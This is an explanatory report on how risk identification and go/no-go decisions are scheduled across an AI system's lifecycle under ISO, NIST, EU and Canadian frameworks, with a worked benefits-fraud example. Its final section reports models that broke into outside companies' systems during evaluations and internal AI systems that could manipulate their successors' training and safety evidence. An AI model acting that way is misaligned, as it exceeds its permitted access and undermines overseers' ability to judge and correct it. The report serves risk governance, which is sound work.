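# Risk identification across an AI system's lifecycle: when it is required, and when a system can be stopped

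## Lifecycle stages, decision points and the frameworks that set them

Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written frameworks that attach duties to the phases of an AI system's life, from the first proposal to shutdown. Under these frameworks, the people who design, build or use a system must look for ways it could do harm, and at some points someone must decide whether the work continues. Some frameworks are law, but most are voluntary, and they differ considerably in when they require people to check for risks again after the first approval.

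Risk identification means finding and describing what could go wrong, how, and for whom, before judging how likely or serious it is. For example, a hospital that wants a model to rank emergency patients by urgency might identify the risk that the model ranks patients who speak little English too low, because nurses write shorter notes about them, and that those patients wait too long as a result. Saying only that "the model might be biased" would be too vague to work with.

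The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists the steps in ISO 31000, its general risk management standard, as identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating, monitoring and communicating risks. The outline in iTeh Standards' *Risk management — Guidelines* puts a preparatory step before these, in which the organisation settles scope, context and criteria. Analysis estimates how likely each risk is and how bad its consequences would be. Evaluation compares that estimate with an acceptance criterion, a standard set in advance that a risk must meet for the work to proceed. Treatment means adding safeguards, and the risk that remains afterwards is called residual risk. Monitoring continues after treatment and often leads the team to repeat the process from the beginning.

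The order of these steps matters because a team can't analyse or treat a risk it hasn't identified. Incomplete identification therefore weakens every later step, and the paperwork doesn't show what was missed. A team that sets its criterion after seeing the results can also choose one that almost any result would meet.

Two documents adapt this sequence to AI. ISO/IEC 23894, as summarised in the OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026), follows the clause structure of ISO 31000, adds AI-specific guidance where the general text falls short, and includes an annex that maps the risk process onto an AI lifecycle. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides similar work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.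 Identification happens mostly under "map", where a team records the system's purpose, setting, users and possible impacts. "Map" matches ISO's identification step only loosely, because it also covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, which ISO would count as analysis.

### The lifecycle as standards bodies draw it

A lifecycle stage is a phase in a system's existence, such as design, development, deployment, operation or retirement. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an agreement among mostly high-income countries that they revised in 2024, lists seven phases:

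- plan and design
- collect and process data
- build models or adapt existing ones
- test, evaluate, verify and validate
- make available for use, or deploy
- operate and monitor
- retire or decommission

The phases often repeat and need not follow this order. The decision to retire a system can come at any time during its operation.

NIST adapted its lifecycle diagram from an OECD framework and gave testing more prominence. In NIST's *Audience* (2023), risk work ideally begins with planning and design, and the people who verify a model are separate from the people who build it. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* treats testing at the design stage, when no system exists yet, as a check on assumptions about whether the planned design, data and method of measurement suit the setting in which people will use the system.

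ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) divide the lifecycle differently. According to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, their terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has these stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, and retirement. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 5338, describes the work done within the stages. India's national edition of ISO/IEC 5338, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), reproduces it without changes. The Indian edition also mentions a re-evaluation stage, during which developers may repeat development and deployment many times to fix bugs and update the system.

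The two schemes differ in ways that affect risk work. ISO/IEC makes inception a separate stage, which produces the final choice between an AI system and a conventional one. The OECD list includes that choice in planning and design, by which point a team may already have settled on AI. However, the OECD list makes data collection a separate phase, so the risks that enter with the data are harder to overlook. ISO/IEC 5338 also applies continuous validation to systems that do not learn while in use, because these systems can still suffer from drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs or in how its outputs relate to reality. For example, an unchanged fraud detector can get worse as fraudsters change their methods.

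ISO/IEC 5338 does not prescribe one lifecycle, and different organisations may own different stages. It does list kinds of decision that AI adds to ordinary engineering. When a system's behaviour no longer meets the requirements, its owner may retire it, reset it and train a new model, or update the specification, contract or documentation to reflect what the system has learned to do. Rewriting the specification can be legitimate, but it is also the easiest way to make a failing system compliant on paper. A reviewer who finds that the requirements changed late should therefore ask whether the system's behaviour had already changed.

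### How a frontier model's lifecycle differs

The OECD and ISO/IEC lists suit an organisation that starts with a purpose and builds a system for it. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is developed differently. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of data. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests, use tools and carry out longer tasks. Staff may then use it inside the company, before or without any public release, which is called internal deployment. After release, developers update it with more post-training on the same base model, new tools and wider access to other software.

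A developer cannot write down the intended purpose of such a model, as NIST's "map" function calls for, because customers will find thousands of purposes. Developers therefore ask what the model can do and test for particular dangerous abilities. Those abilities appear during training, sometimes well before what the OECD list counts as deployment. A thief could copy the model, or an employee could connect it to the company's own systems, before it is released, so a single review just before public release comes too late for some risks.

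Release also starts new lifecycles in other organisations. A bank that builds a loan assistant on someone else's model has its own design stage, tests and launch decision. EU law distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* warns that deployers may not recognise the risks that their particular use brings, and that developers often do not know how others will use what they built. Each side has information that the other needs to identify risks, and neither gets it automatically.

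### Where go/no-go decisions come from

A go/no-go decision is a point at which a named person or body must decide whether the work proceeds, proceeds with conditions, waits or ends. Engineers on large public programmes were splitting projects into phases, with a formal review before each new phase, long before AI frameworks did. NASA calls these moments key decision points and designates a decision authority for each. Manufacturers developed a similar scheme for new products, which the Canadian researcher Robert Cooper called stage-gate systems in a 1990 article. At each of Cooper's gates, a team brings required documents, and managers judge them against set criteria and choose go, kill, hold or recycle, which means more work on the same stage. Much of the motive was financial, because later stages usually cost more than earlier ones and a firm saves money by ending weak projects early.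 AI frameworks have borrowed the form to prevent harm, but the more a company has spent on a system, the harder it becomes for anyone inside to stop it.

ISO/IEC 5338 allows for entry and exit criteria between stages and mentions "gates" at which a governing body can consider key questions, but only in notes, which are explanatory and not binding in ISO standards. NIST more directly expects an organisation that has completed the "map" function to know enough for "an initial go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy a system. It also wants executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about risk. Where the risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already happening, NIST says that development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risk sufficiently.

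However, NIST leaves each organisation to decide what risk is unacceptable, within existing laws and sector rules. Organisations may also choose among the framework's categories and, once governance is in place, carry out its functions in any order. So when a company says it follows the NIST framework, an outsider learns little about whether anyone could have halted the project, and nothing about how much risk the company was prepared to accept.

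### Four ways to schedule an assessment

Every framework needs a rule for when people must assess risks. A trigger is an event, date or measured value that obliges someone to assess the risks again. A reassessment repeats risk identification and analysis, in whole or in part, after the first approval. Frameworks use four kinds of rule, based on lifecycle stage, calendar, event or measured threshold.

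Assessment by stage means assessing risks before a system is built, before it is released and before it is retired. The results come while they can still change the plan, and they fit easily with a go/no-go decision. The approach is weaker after launch, when a system may run for years without entering a new stage. NIST also cautions that risks measured in a laboratory before launch may differ from those that emerge in real settings. For frontier models the stages are harder to separate, since a company may be using one version internally, selling another and training a third.

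A calendar rule triggers a review even if nobody has noticed a change. A harmful change can go unexamined for at most the interval between reviews, and for about half that on average if changes are equally likely at any time. With annual reviews, that means up to a year, and about six months on average. Scheduled reviews catch slow drift and outdated assumptions, which no single event would reveal, but they catch fast changes too late. When little has changed, reviewers may also start copying the previous year's answers. NIST asks organisations to determine how often they will review but suggests no interval, so a reader would need to check each organisation's policy for one.

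Event rules respond faster. They can oblige a team to reopen its assessment when there is a new group of users, a new data source, a model update, an accident or a change in the law. NIST lists changed operating settings, along with drift in the data and the model, among the reasons to check regularly whether existing measurements still work. But event rules only work if somebody notices the event and classifies it correctly. EU law calls a change a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. Several small updates may each fall short of that definition but together produce a different system. A deployer may also never learn that its supplier has changed the underlying model.

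A threshold rule ties a decision to a number, such as an error rate, a statistical measure of drift, a score on a test of dangerous skills, or the amount of computing power used in training. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which their frameworks require stronger safeguards or a halt. Some also set a lower alert threshold to warn them that the model may reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment.

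A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two levels must be. Let C be the capability threshold, T the time between assessments, g the fastest expected growth in the score per month, and e the amount by which a test may understate the model's true ability. The alert threshold A then has to satisfy

A ≤ C − gT − e.

Suppose C is 60 points, the score can rise by g = 3 points a month, assessments come every 4 months and the test may read 5 points low. The alert threshold can then be no higher than 60 − 12 − 5 = 43. The 17 points between this threshold and C are a safety margin, the distance kept between the measured risk and the limit to allow for errors and later changes. The weak point is g, because if a new training method makes the score jump suddenly, the margin offers much less protection than it seemed to.

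Thresholds also cover only risks that someone can measure. Loss of public trust, or workers gradually losing a skill, may have no usable measure, and people tend to watch the risks they have numbers for. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, which at least keeps those risks on record.

### What the frameworks require, and of whom

The frameworks include standards, regulation, public-sector policies and company policies. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's whole AI management system, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation meets them. The EU AI Act is a regulation with separate duties for high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, and for general-purpose models. Providers can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the Act's duties for those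 models. In the public sector, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 for federal agencies in April 2025, and Canada has its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The most important company documents for frontier models are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Framework | Whom it addresses | Does it bind? | Main scheduling rules |
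|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | No | Stage; calendar, at an interval the organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | No, unless a contract demands it; certification available | Calendar; event |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and 5338 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | No | Stage; calendar; event |
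| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, with fewer duties for deployers | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Stage; regular review with no fixed interval; event |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the models | Yes, since August 2025 | Threshold for systemic risk, then continuing duties |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Providers of models with systemic risk | Signing is voluntary; the duties behind it are law | All four |
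| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Yes, for agencies | Stage; continuing monitoring |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Yes, for departments | Stage; calendar; event |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | The company that wrote each one | Mainly a company's own commitment | Threshold, combined with stage |

The last row needs a qualification because California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The companies still write the framework, including its thresholds, and can revise it.

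### Legal status in December 2026

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its framework, called the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework 2.0. In *AI Risk Management Framework Updated*, a report for the trade site ISSSource, gHale (2026) attributes the new name to the US administration's effort to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The guidelines remain voluntary and keep the four functions and 72 subcategories. The draft aligns the functions more closely with the lifecycle and puts more emphasis on generative AI and on agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Comments close on 8 February 2027, and version 1.0 remains the one to cite until NIST issues a final text.

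The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone its requirements for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as AI in medical devices. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that are to check compliance.

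The rules are more lenient for systems already in use. If a company puts a CV-screening tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. This gives vendors some reason to launch early and change little. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the designs don't change.

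The missing standards include prEN 18228, on risk management, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (July 2026) describes the postponement as giving the committee time to publish the AI Act standards. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a provider following it complies with the duties it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a provider this presumption. ISO 31000 also defines risk differently from the Act, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, in practice usually the organisation's own, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A provider that starts from its business objectives may list many risks and still miss harms to the people the Act is meant to protect.

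Other parts of the Act already apply. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and since 2 December 2026 they have also covered certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. If a product is designed to generate such material, the Act rules it out before any company review begins.

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change that date. The developer of a new frontier model therefore already has enforceable EU duties to assess risk, while the maker of a hiring tool built on that model does not have to meet the Act's high-risk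 requirements until 2 December 2027.

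## Identifying risks before anything is built

The first go/no-go decision comes while a system is still a proposal. NIST expects it after the "map" function. There is no model to test yet, so the team works from a written description of what the system is for, who will use it, which parts will come from other suppliers, and what has gone wrong with similar systems.

Suppose a government agency receives 50,000 benefit claims a month, one per person, and wants a tool that screens them for fraud. The agency plans to suspend payment on every claim the tool flags until a caseworker has checked it.

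### From purpose to parts

The team starts with the system's purpose and setting, its users, the relevant laws and the assumptions behind the plan, all of which NIST covers in MAP 1.1. "Flagging claims with undeclared income for a caseworker to check" is a purpose specific enough to examine, whereas "detecting fraud" is too loose because it could mean finding anything from hidden earnings to a false address. NIST's *Map*, a chapter of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, recommends that teams learn, before design begins, how to evaluate scientific claims about a system's performance. The agency should therefore look for evidence that anyone can predict undeclared income from the data it holds.

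MAP 1.5 concerns risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept. NIST suggests setting a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system, and keeping go/no-go decisions independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests. Suppose the agency decides that at least half of the people whose payments it suspends must have committed fraud. It should write down this acceptance criterion before anyone estimates the tool's error rates. A minister who has already announced savings from the tool shouldn't choose the criterion.

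Next, the team works out whom the system could affect. ISO/IEC 42005, the May 2025 guidance on AI impact assessments (ISO, 2025), helps here because it focuses on individuals, groups and society rather than mainly on the organisation's own objectives. The final draft defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it or believes they are. For the agency, this includes claimants' children and landlords, who depend on the money but don't use the tool.

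MAP 3.2 covers the costs of errors, including non-monetary costs. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Fergusson, 2023) lists the Playbook's advice for this step, which is to record who or what could be harmed, when and how, and to consult outsiders when the harm isn't obvious. One of the agency's entries might read: "A claimant works irregular shifts. The tool mistakes a good month for hidden income, the payment stops just before rent is due, and the claimant falls into arrears."

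The team also has to consider misuse. ISO defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as unintended use that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". For example, a busy caseworker might treat a flag as proof, or managers might use the scores to choose whom to prosecute. But a fraudster who learns which answers avoid a flag is not an intended user, so a team that relied on this definition alone could overlook evasion. The AI Act's definition is wider and includes misuse that may result from any reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

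Under MAP 4.1, NIST asks for a way to map the technical and legal risks of third-party software and data. The Playbook actions that Fergusson lists include inventorying everything the system needs from outside, such as foundation models and proprietary data, and reviewing suppliers' release schedules. If the agency's tool relied on a vendor's language model to read claimants' letters, an update to that model could change who gets flagged.

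Finally, the team asks whether it needs AI. NIST recommends checking for more trustworthy alternatives, including mostly manual ones. The agency could compare claims with payroll records, or send claimants a message each month asking whether their income has changed. It should judge these options by the same criterion as the tool. The people hired to build the tool are probably not the best people to make this comparison.

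### Three ways to find hazards

Working through these topics identifies some risks, but mostly ones that a participant had already thought of. Safety engineers use more systematic methods to find others.

One way to identify risks before anything is built is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team exercise that dates from the 1960s. As *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* describes it, the team splits a process into parts and steps, then uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to look for departures from what should happen. For each plausible departure, the team records causes, effects and existing safeguards, and recommends a design change if the safeguards are too weak. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), engineers first applied HAZOP to computer systems in 1992 and have more recently applied it to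 systems that learn, such as self-driving cars.

SHARD, a variant for software, uses five guide words. The table applies them to one step in the agency's plan, in which the tool sends a flag and payment stops.

| Guide word | What could happen | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The tool doesn't flag a fraudulent claim | The agency keeps paying |
| Commission | The tool flags an honest claim | The claimant loses income |
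| Early | The flag comes before the month's payroll data | Income that the claimant did report looks hidden |
| Late | The flag comes after payment | The agency tries to recover money that the claimant has spent |
| Value | The flag gives the wrong reason | The caseworker checks the wrong evidence |

HAZOP is good at finding departures from the plan, but harm can also occur when every part works as planned. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, is better suited to this problem because it examines how people and machines control one another. It has four steps:

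1. Define the losses to avoid and the hazards, or conditions that could lead to them. Each hazard becomes a constraint when the team turns it around. For the agency, the loss might be an honest claimant going without rent money, the hazard a suspension that nobody reviews, and the constraint a rule that someone reviews every suspension within two days.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
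3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe. The action might be missing when someone needs it, present when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or the wrong length.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.

For the agency, one control action is a caseworker restoring a payment, which is unsafe if done late. Delays might occur because the tool sends flags faster than caseworkers can clear them, and the team that sets the tool's sensitivity never sees the queue. This could happen even with the tool and the caseworkers all working as planned. The agency might address it by reporting the length of the queue to that team and restoring payments automatically after two days.

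Researchers have only recently begun to use STPA on frontier AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A developer can write this constraint before training begins, although it can't yet know what those capabilities will be.

STPA can take a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that analysts check each control action against four types of failure, and often find all four. For a system with 25 control actions, they could therefore list 100 unsafe actions before looking for causes. Choosing which losses to consider also takes judgement. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such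 as a plane crash. Officials may well disagree about whether a week's delay in a benefit payment counts as a loss.

Searching for past incidents is simpler. NIST lists public incident reports in MAP 5.1 as one source for judging impacts. The team searches incident databases, court rulings, audits and news reports by task and setting. For each case, it writes down how the harm happened and asks which part of the new plan would prevent it. The agency would soon find Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged people's annual income across the year and wrongly demanded money from many whose earnings had varied. That case would confirm that irregular work is a serious problem for any such tool.

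Incident searches only find harms that someone noticed and reported, so an empty result is weak evidence that a new kind of system is safe. They also rarely show how many similar systems caused no trouble, which makes it hard to estimate how likely harm is. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) recommends analysing past incidents but warns that AI projects lack historical data, and suggests combining the available data with expert judgement and experiments.

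### How the methods compare on AI systems

The closest comparison on an AI product is *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), which applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to a text-to-image system. In FMEA, analysts list how each step or component could fail and score each failure for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. The study applied both methods at three points: preparing training data, combining the model with content filters, and use by a filmmaker. It drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who had built or evaluated such systems. Each analysis took the lead author roughly 10 to 12 hours.

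FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 possible failures at the three points, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe actions, a total of 47 each. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words used by particular social groups. STPA also found problems between teams. For example, the responsible-AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting STPA before FMEA, because changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing a single part.

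The difference in what the methods found is more useful than their equal totals, since a team that had used only FMEA could have missed the late handover. The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good. The same person led all six analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to another, and none of the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The lists were also intentionally incomplete.

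In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues applied both SHARD and STPA to a robot that would hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position during breast X-rays. They first mapped the procedure in eight stages with clinicians, engineers and patient representatives. Using SHARD, they found many timing problems, such as the robot moving before anyone had confirmed the patient's posture. Using STPA, which they limited to human actions, they also identified possible errors such as a radiographer approving a posture before the patient was still, or a patient not mentioning discomfort.

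These findings changed the specification. The original required the robot to respond to a radiographer's command in under one second. In the revised version, the robot carries out a command only after the safety conditions are met, and the one-second limit starts then. Stefanakos and colleagues used the two methods for different tasks, so their work shows that the methods can complement each other, but not which one finds more risks.

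Evidence from other automated systems is mixed. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* cites a review of 29 methods for autonomous ships in which STPA met every criterion, but the criteria covered what a method can analyse, not how many real hazards it found. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites a trial of four methods, including HAZOP, STPA and FMEA, on automatic braking in cars, in which each method had strengths and weaknesses.

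Few studies check whether hazards listed before a system is built later cause harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that the scenarios STPA produces could inform risk assessments better than unstructured hazard analysis, but this is an expectation, not a measured result.

### Putting numbers on the proposal

MAP 5.1 then calls for the team to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact on its list. Suppose the agency estimates that 2% of the 50,000 monthly claims are fraudulent, and that the tool would catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 5% of honest claims.

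| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 2,450 | 46,550 | 49,000 |
| Total | 3,250 | 46,750 | 50,000 |

The tool would flag 3,250 people, and 2,450 of them (about 75%) would be honest. Its errors on honest claims are fairly rare, but there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one. The tool classifies 47,350 claims correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 94.7% accurate, even though a tool that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

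Let p be the share of claims that are fraudulent, d the share of fraud the tool catches, and f the share of honest claims it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who have committed fraud is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

By the agency's estimates, about 25% of the people the tool flagged would have committed fraud, far below the 50% the agency set as its criterion. Even catching all 1,000 fraudulent claims would raise this share only to 29%. To reach 50% at the original detection rate, the agency would have to reduce wrongful flags from 5% to about 1.6% of honest claims. Unless it has a credible way to do that, it can refuse the proposal before collecting any data or training a model.

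Supporters of the tool could reasonably reply that it is much better than checking claims at random. Caseworkers who picked 3,250 claims at random would expect to find 65 fraudulent ones, compared with the tool's 800. This is a good argument for using the tool to decide which files to read, but a weaker one for stopping payments before anyone has read them. The agency could drop the automatic suspension and submit a new proposal, with its own criterion for checks that leave payments running, but it shouldn't relax the old criterion because the tool failed it.

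A standard risk score can hide how many people a system affects. The UK government suggests rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying them. The tool is almost certain to wrongly flag some honest people, so the likelihood is 5. If the team rates the impact on each person as 3, the score is 15, whether the tool flags 25 honest people a month or 2,450. The team should record the number of people affected alongside the score.

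### What the rules require at this stage

The agency's tool would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, because that category includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. The text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the lifecycle. They must identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended (Article 9(2)(a)). They must also estimate and evaluate risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse (Article 9(2)(b)).

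Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through design, development or technical information. This includes wrongful flags, because the provider can make the tool less sensitive. A shortage of caseworkers is harder to classify, since the provider can't hire them but can tell the agency how many checks to expect. The limit probably excludes the question of whether a government should stop payments on suspicion at all. Read literally, Article 9(3) could even exclude a serious risk because nobody can design it away. Article 9(5) requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable, but the same limit applies to it, so it is unclear how much this helps.

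Article 9 doesn't require providers to compare the system with non-AI alternatives or make a formal decision before development starts. A provider could therefore comply without considering whether to build the system at all.

ISO/IEC 42005 is more flexible about timing. In the final draft, each organisation decides when to carry out impact assessments and how thorough to make them. It may also use a shorter assessment to decide which systems need a full one, as long as it documents what counts as high-risk. The danger is that a team can avoid the full assessment by rating its own project as low-risk when it knows least about the project.

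Canada is more specific about timing. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, so a tool that only flags claims for a caseworker could be included. Departments should complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* at the beginning of design and again before production, to check that the answers match the system they built. They must also consult their lawyers from the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything.

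The binding deadline for the assessment is later. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to complete and release the final results before production. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that they also approve the results. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability. A reviewer should ask to see the design-stage assessment, because the published one may date from after the system was built.

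The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has 15% deducted from its risk score. For example, a project with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it at Level III (high impact). With the deduction, it scores 48% and falls to Level II (moderate impact). The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Even Level IV, the highest, doesn't by itself require the department to abandon the project.

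### When too little is known to refuse

One objection to refusing a project this early is that every figure is a guess. The agency has no model yet, so it can't know the tool's error rates, and it may not know how common fraud is. It could reject a useful system because of wrong estimates.

Sometimes, though, rough ranges are enough to make the decision. Suppose the agency thinks that between 1% and 3% of claims are fraudulent, that the tool would catch between 60% and 95% of them, and that it would wrongly flag between 3% and 8% of honest claims. At the most favourable end of each range, the tool would flag 1,425 fraudulent claims and 1,455 honest ones. Just under half of the people flagged would have committed fraud, so the proposal would still fail the criterion. The agency can refuse it without knowing the true figures, provided they fall within its ranges.

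If the team can't produce credible ranges, NIST suggests that the team may consider a no-go decision because the risk is too difficult to map. The Government of Canada instead requires a department to select the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question in the assessment. A team that has investigated little could therefore get a lower impact level than one that has looked carefully and found problems. The second assessment should correct some of this, but it takes place after the department has built the system.

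The main reply to the objection is that changes cost least at this stage. The agency can remove the automatic suspension by editing a proposal. A year later, it might have to renegotiate a contract, retrain staff and explain to ministers why the promised savings have disappeared. The UK government also advises that teams can deal with risks most effectively if they identify them at the outset. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that people often recognise harms from machine learning only after they have occurred, when they are much harder and more expensive to reduce. The claim that early changes cost less is plausible, but it is based more on general engineering experience than on measured costs from AI projects.

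Low cost is also a better reason to change a plan than to abandon it. When an organisation refuses a project, nobody finds out whether the system would have worked, so mistaken refusals are hard to detect. If the likely results fall on both sides of the criterion, the agency could delay the decision and test a simple model on past claims. That test would be biased, because the agency only knows the truth about claims that someone chose to investigate. Some problems may appear only in live use, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a model for screening welfare applications.

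The agency could also approve development with conditions. It might require the tool to wrongly flag no more than 1.6% of honest claims while still catching 80% of fraud, and name the official who must end the project if the tool can't do both. The development team would then know what to test for, and the official could compare the results with requirements the agency set before spending much money.

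## Checks during development, training and internal use

A benefits agency's fraud tool can't stop anyone's payment while it is still in development. The developers can run each version on past claims, count the honest claimants it would have flagged, and discard the versions that flag too many. Mistakes at this stage cost money but don't leave anyone unable to pay rent, so a careful review just before launch is still early enough to prevent that harm.

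A frontier model can do harm much earlier, during training and evaluation. Part of its training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Many of these tasks involve running code or using tools, so a badly isolated model can affect other people's computers. Evaluations can be riskier still, because evaluators may turn off some safeguards to find out the most a model could do. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

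A thief who copies an unreleased model takes its weights, the numbers that training produces. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that people who obtain the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards.

Ordinary use inside the company carries a less obvious risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes AI systems that staff rely on so heavily that the systems could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A review just before public release could come months too late to prevent this.

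### Trigger points in the EU Code

Measure 1.2 of the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice commits signatories to lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's lifecycle. Signatories choose these points and must describe and justify them in their safety frameworks. The Code suggests six ways to define trigger points, and the table gives a made-up example of each.

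| Basis for the trigger | Possible trigger point | What the check might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Every four weeks during training | Gradual gains from many small changes |
| Training compute (computation used in training) | Each time the total grows by half | Gains from a larger training run |
| Development stage | After pretraining, before reinforcement learning | Dangerous knowledge the model already has before it practises with tools |
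| User access | Before more than 100 employees can use the model | Accidents and misuse that become likelier with more users |
| Inference compute (computation used in answering) | Before the model may reason for ten times as long | Abilities that appear only when the model works for longer |
| Affordances (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) | Before the model gets internet access | Ways to cause harm that a closed test left out |

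A company that used only one of these would miss many risks. For example, connecting a model to the internet would make it more dangerous without changing its weights or using more training compute.

The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the Code's standards for full model evaluations, so a company can run them often and with little effort. Their results, monitoring after release, and serious incidents can lead the company to widen or deepen its assessment, or to carry out a full one. In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It must do all this at least once before it puts the model on the market.

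However, the Code doesn't specify what test result requires a full assessment. One company might commit in advance to a full assessment within two weeks of any score above 40 on its hacking test. Another might let staff decide after seeing the score, when a full assessment would delay a planned launch. A reviewer should therefore ask what result would have led to a full assessment, and when the company chose that threshold.

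### How early an alert has to come

A trigger point is only useful if it leaves enough time to act, so Google sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. At these levels, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, analyse the risk and prepare a response, usually with stronger security or safeguards.

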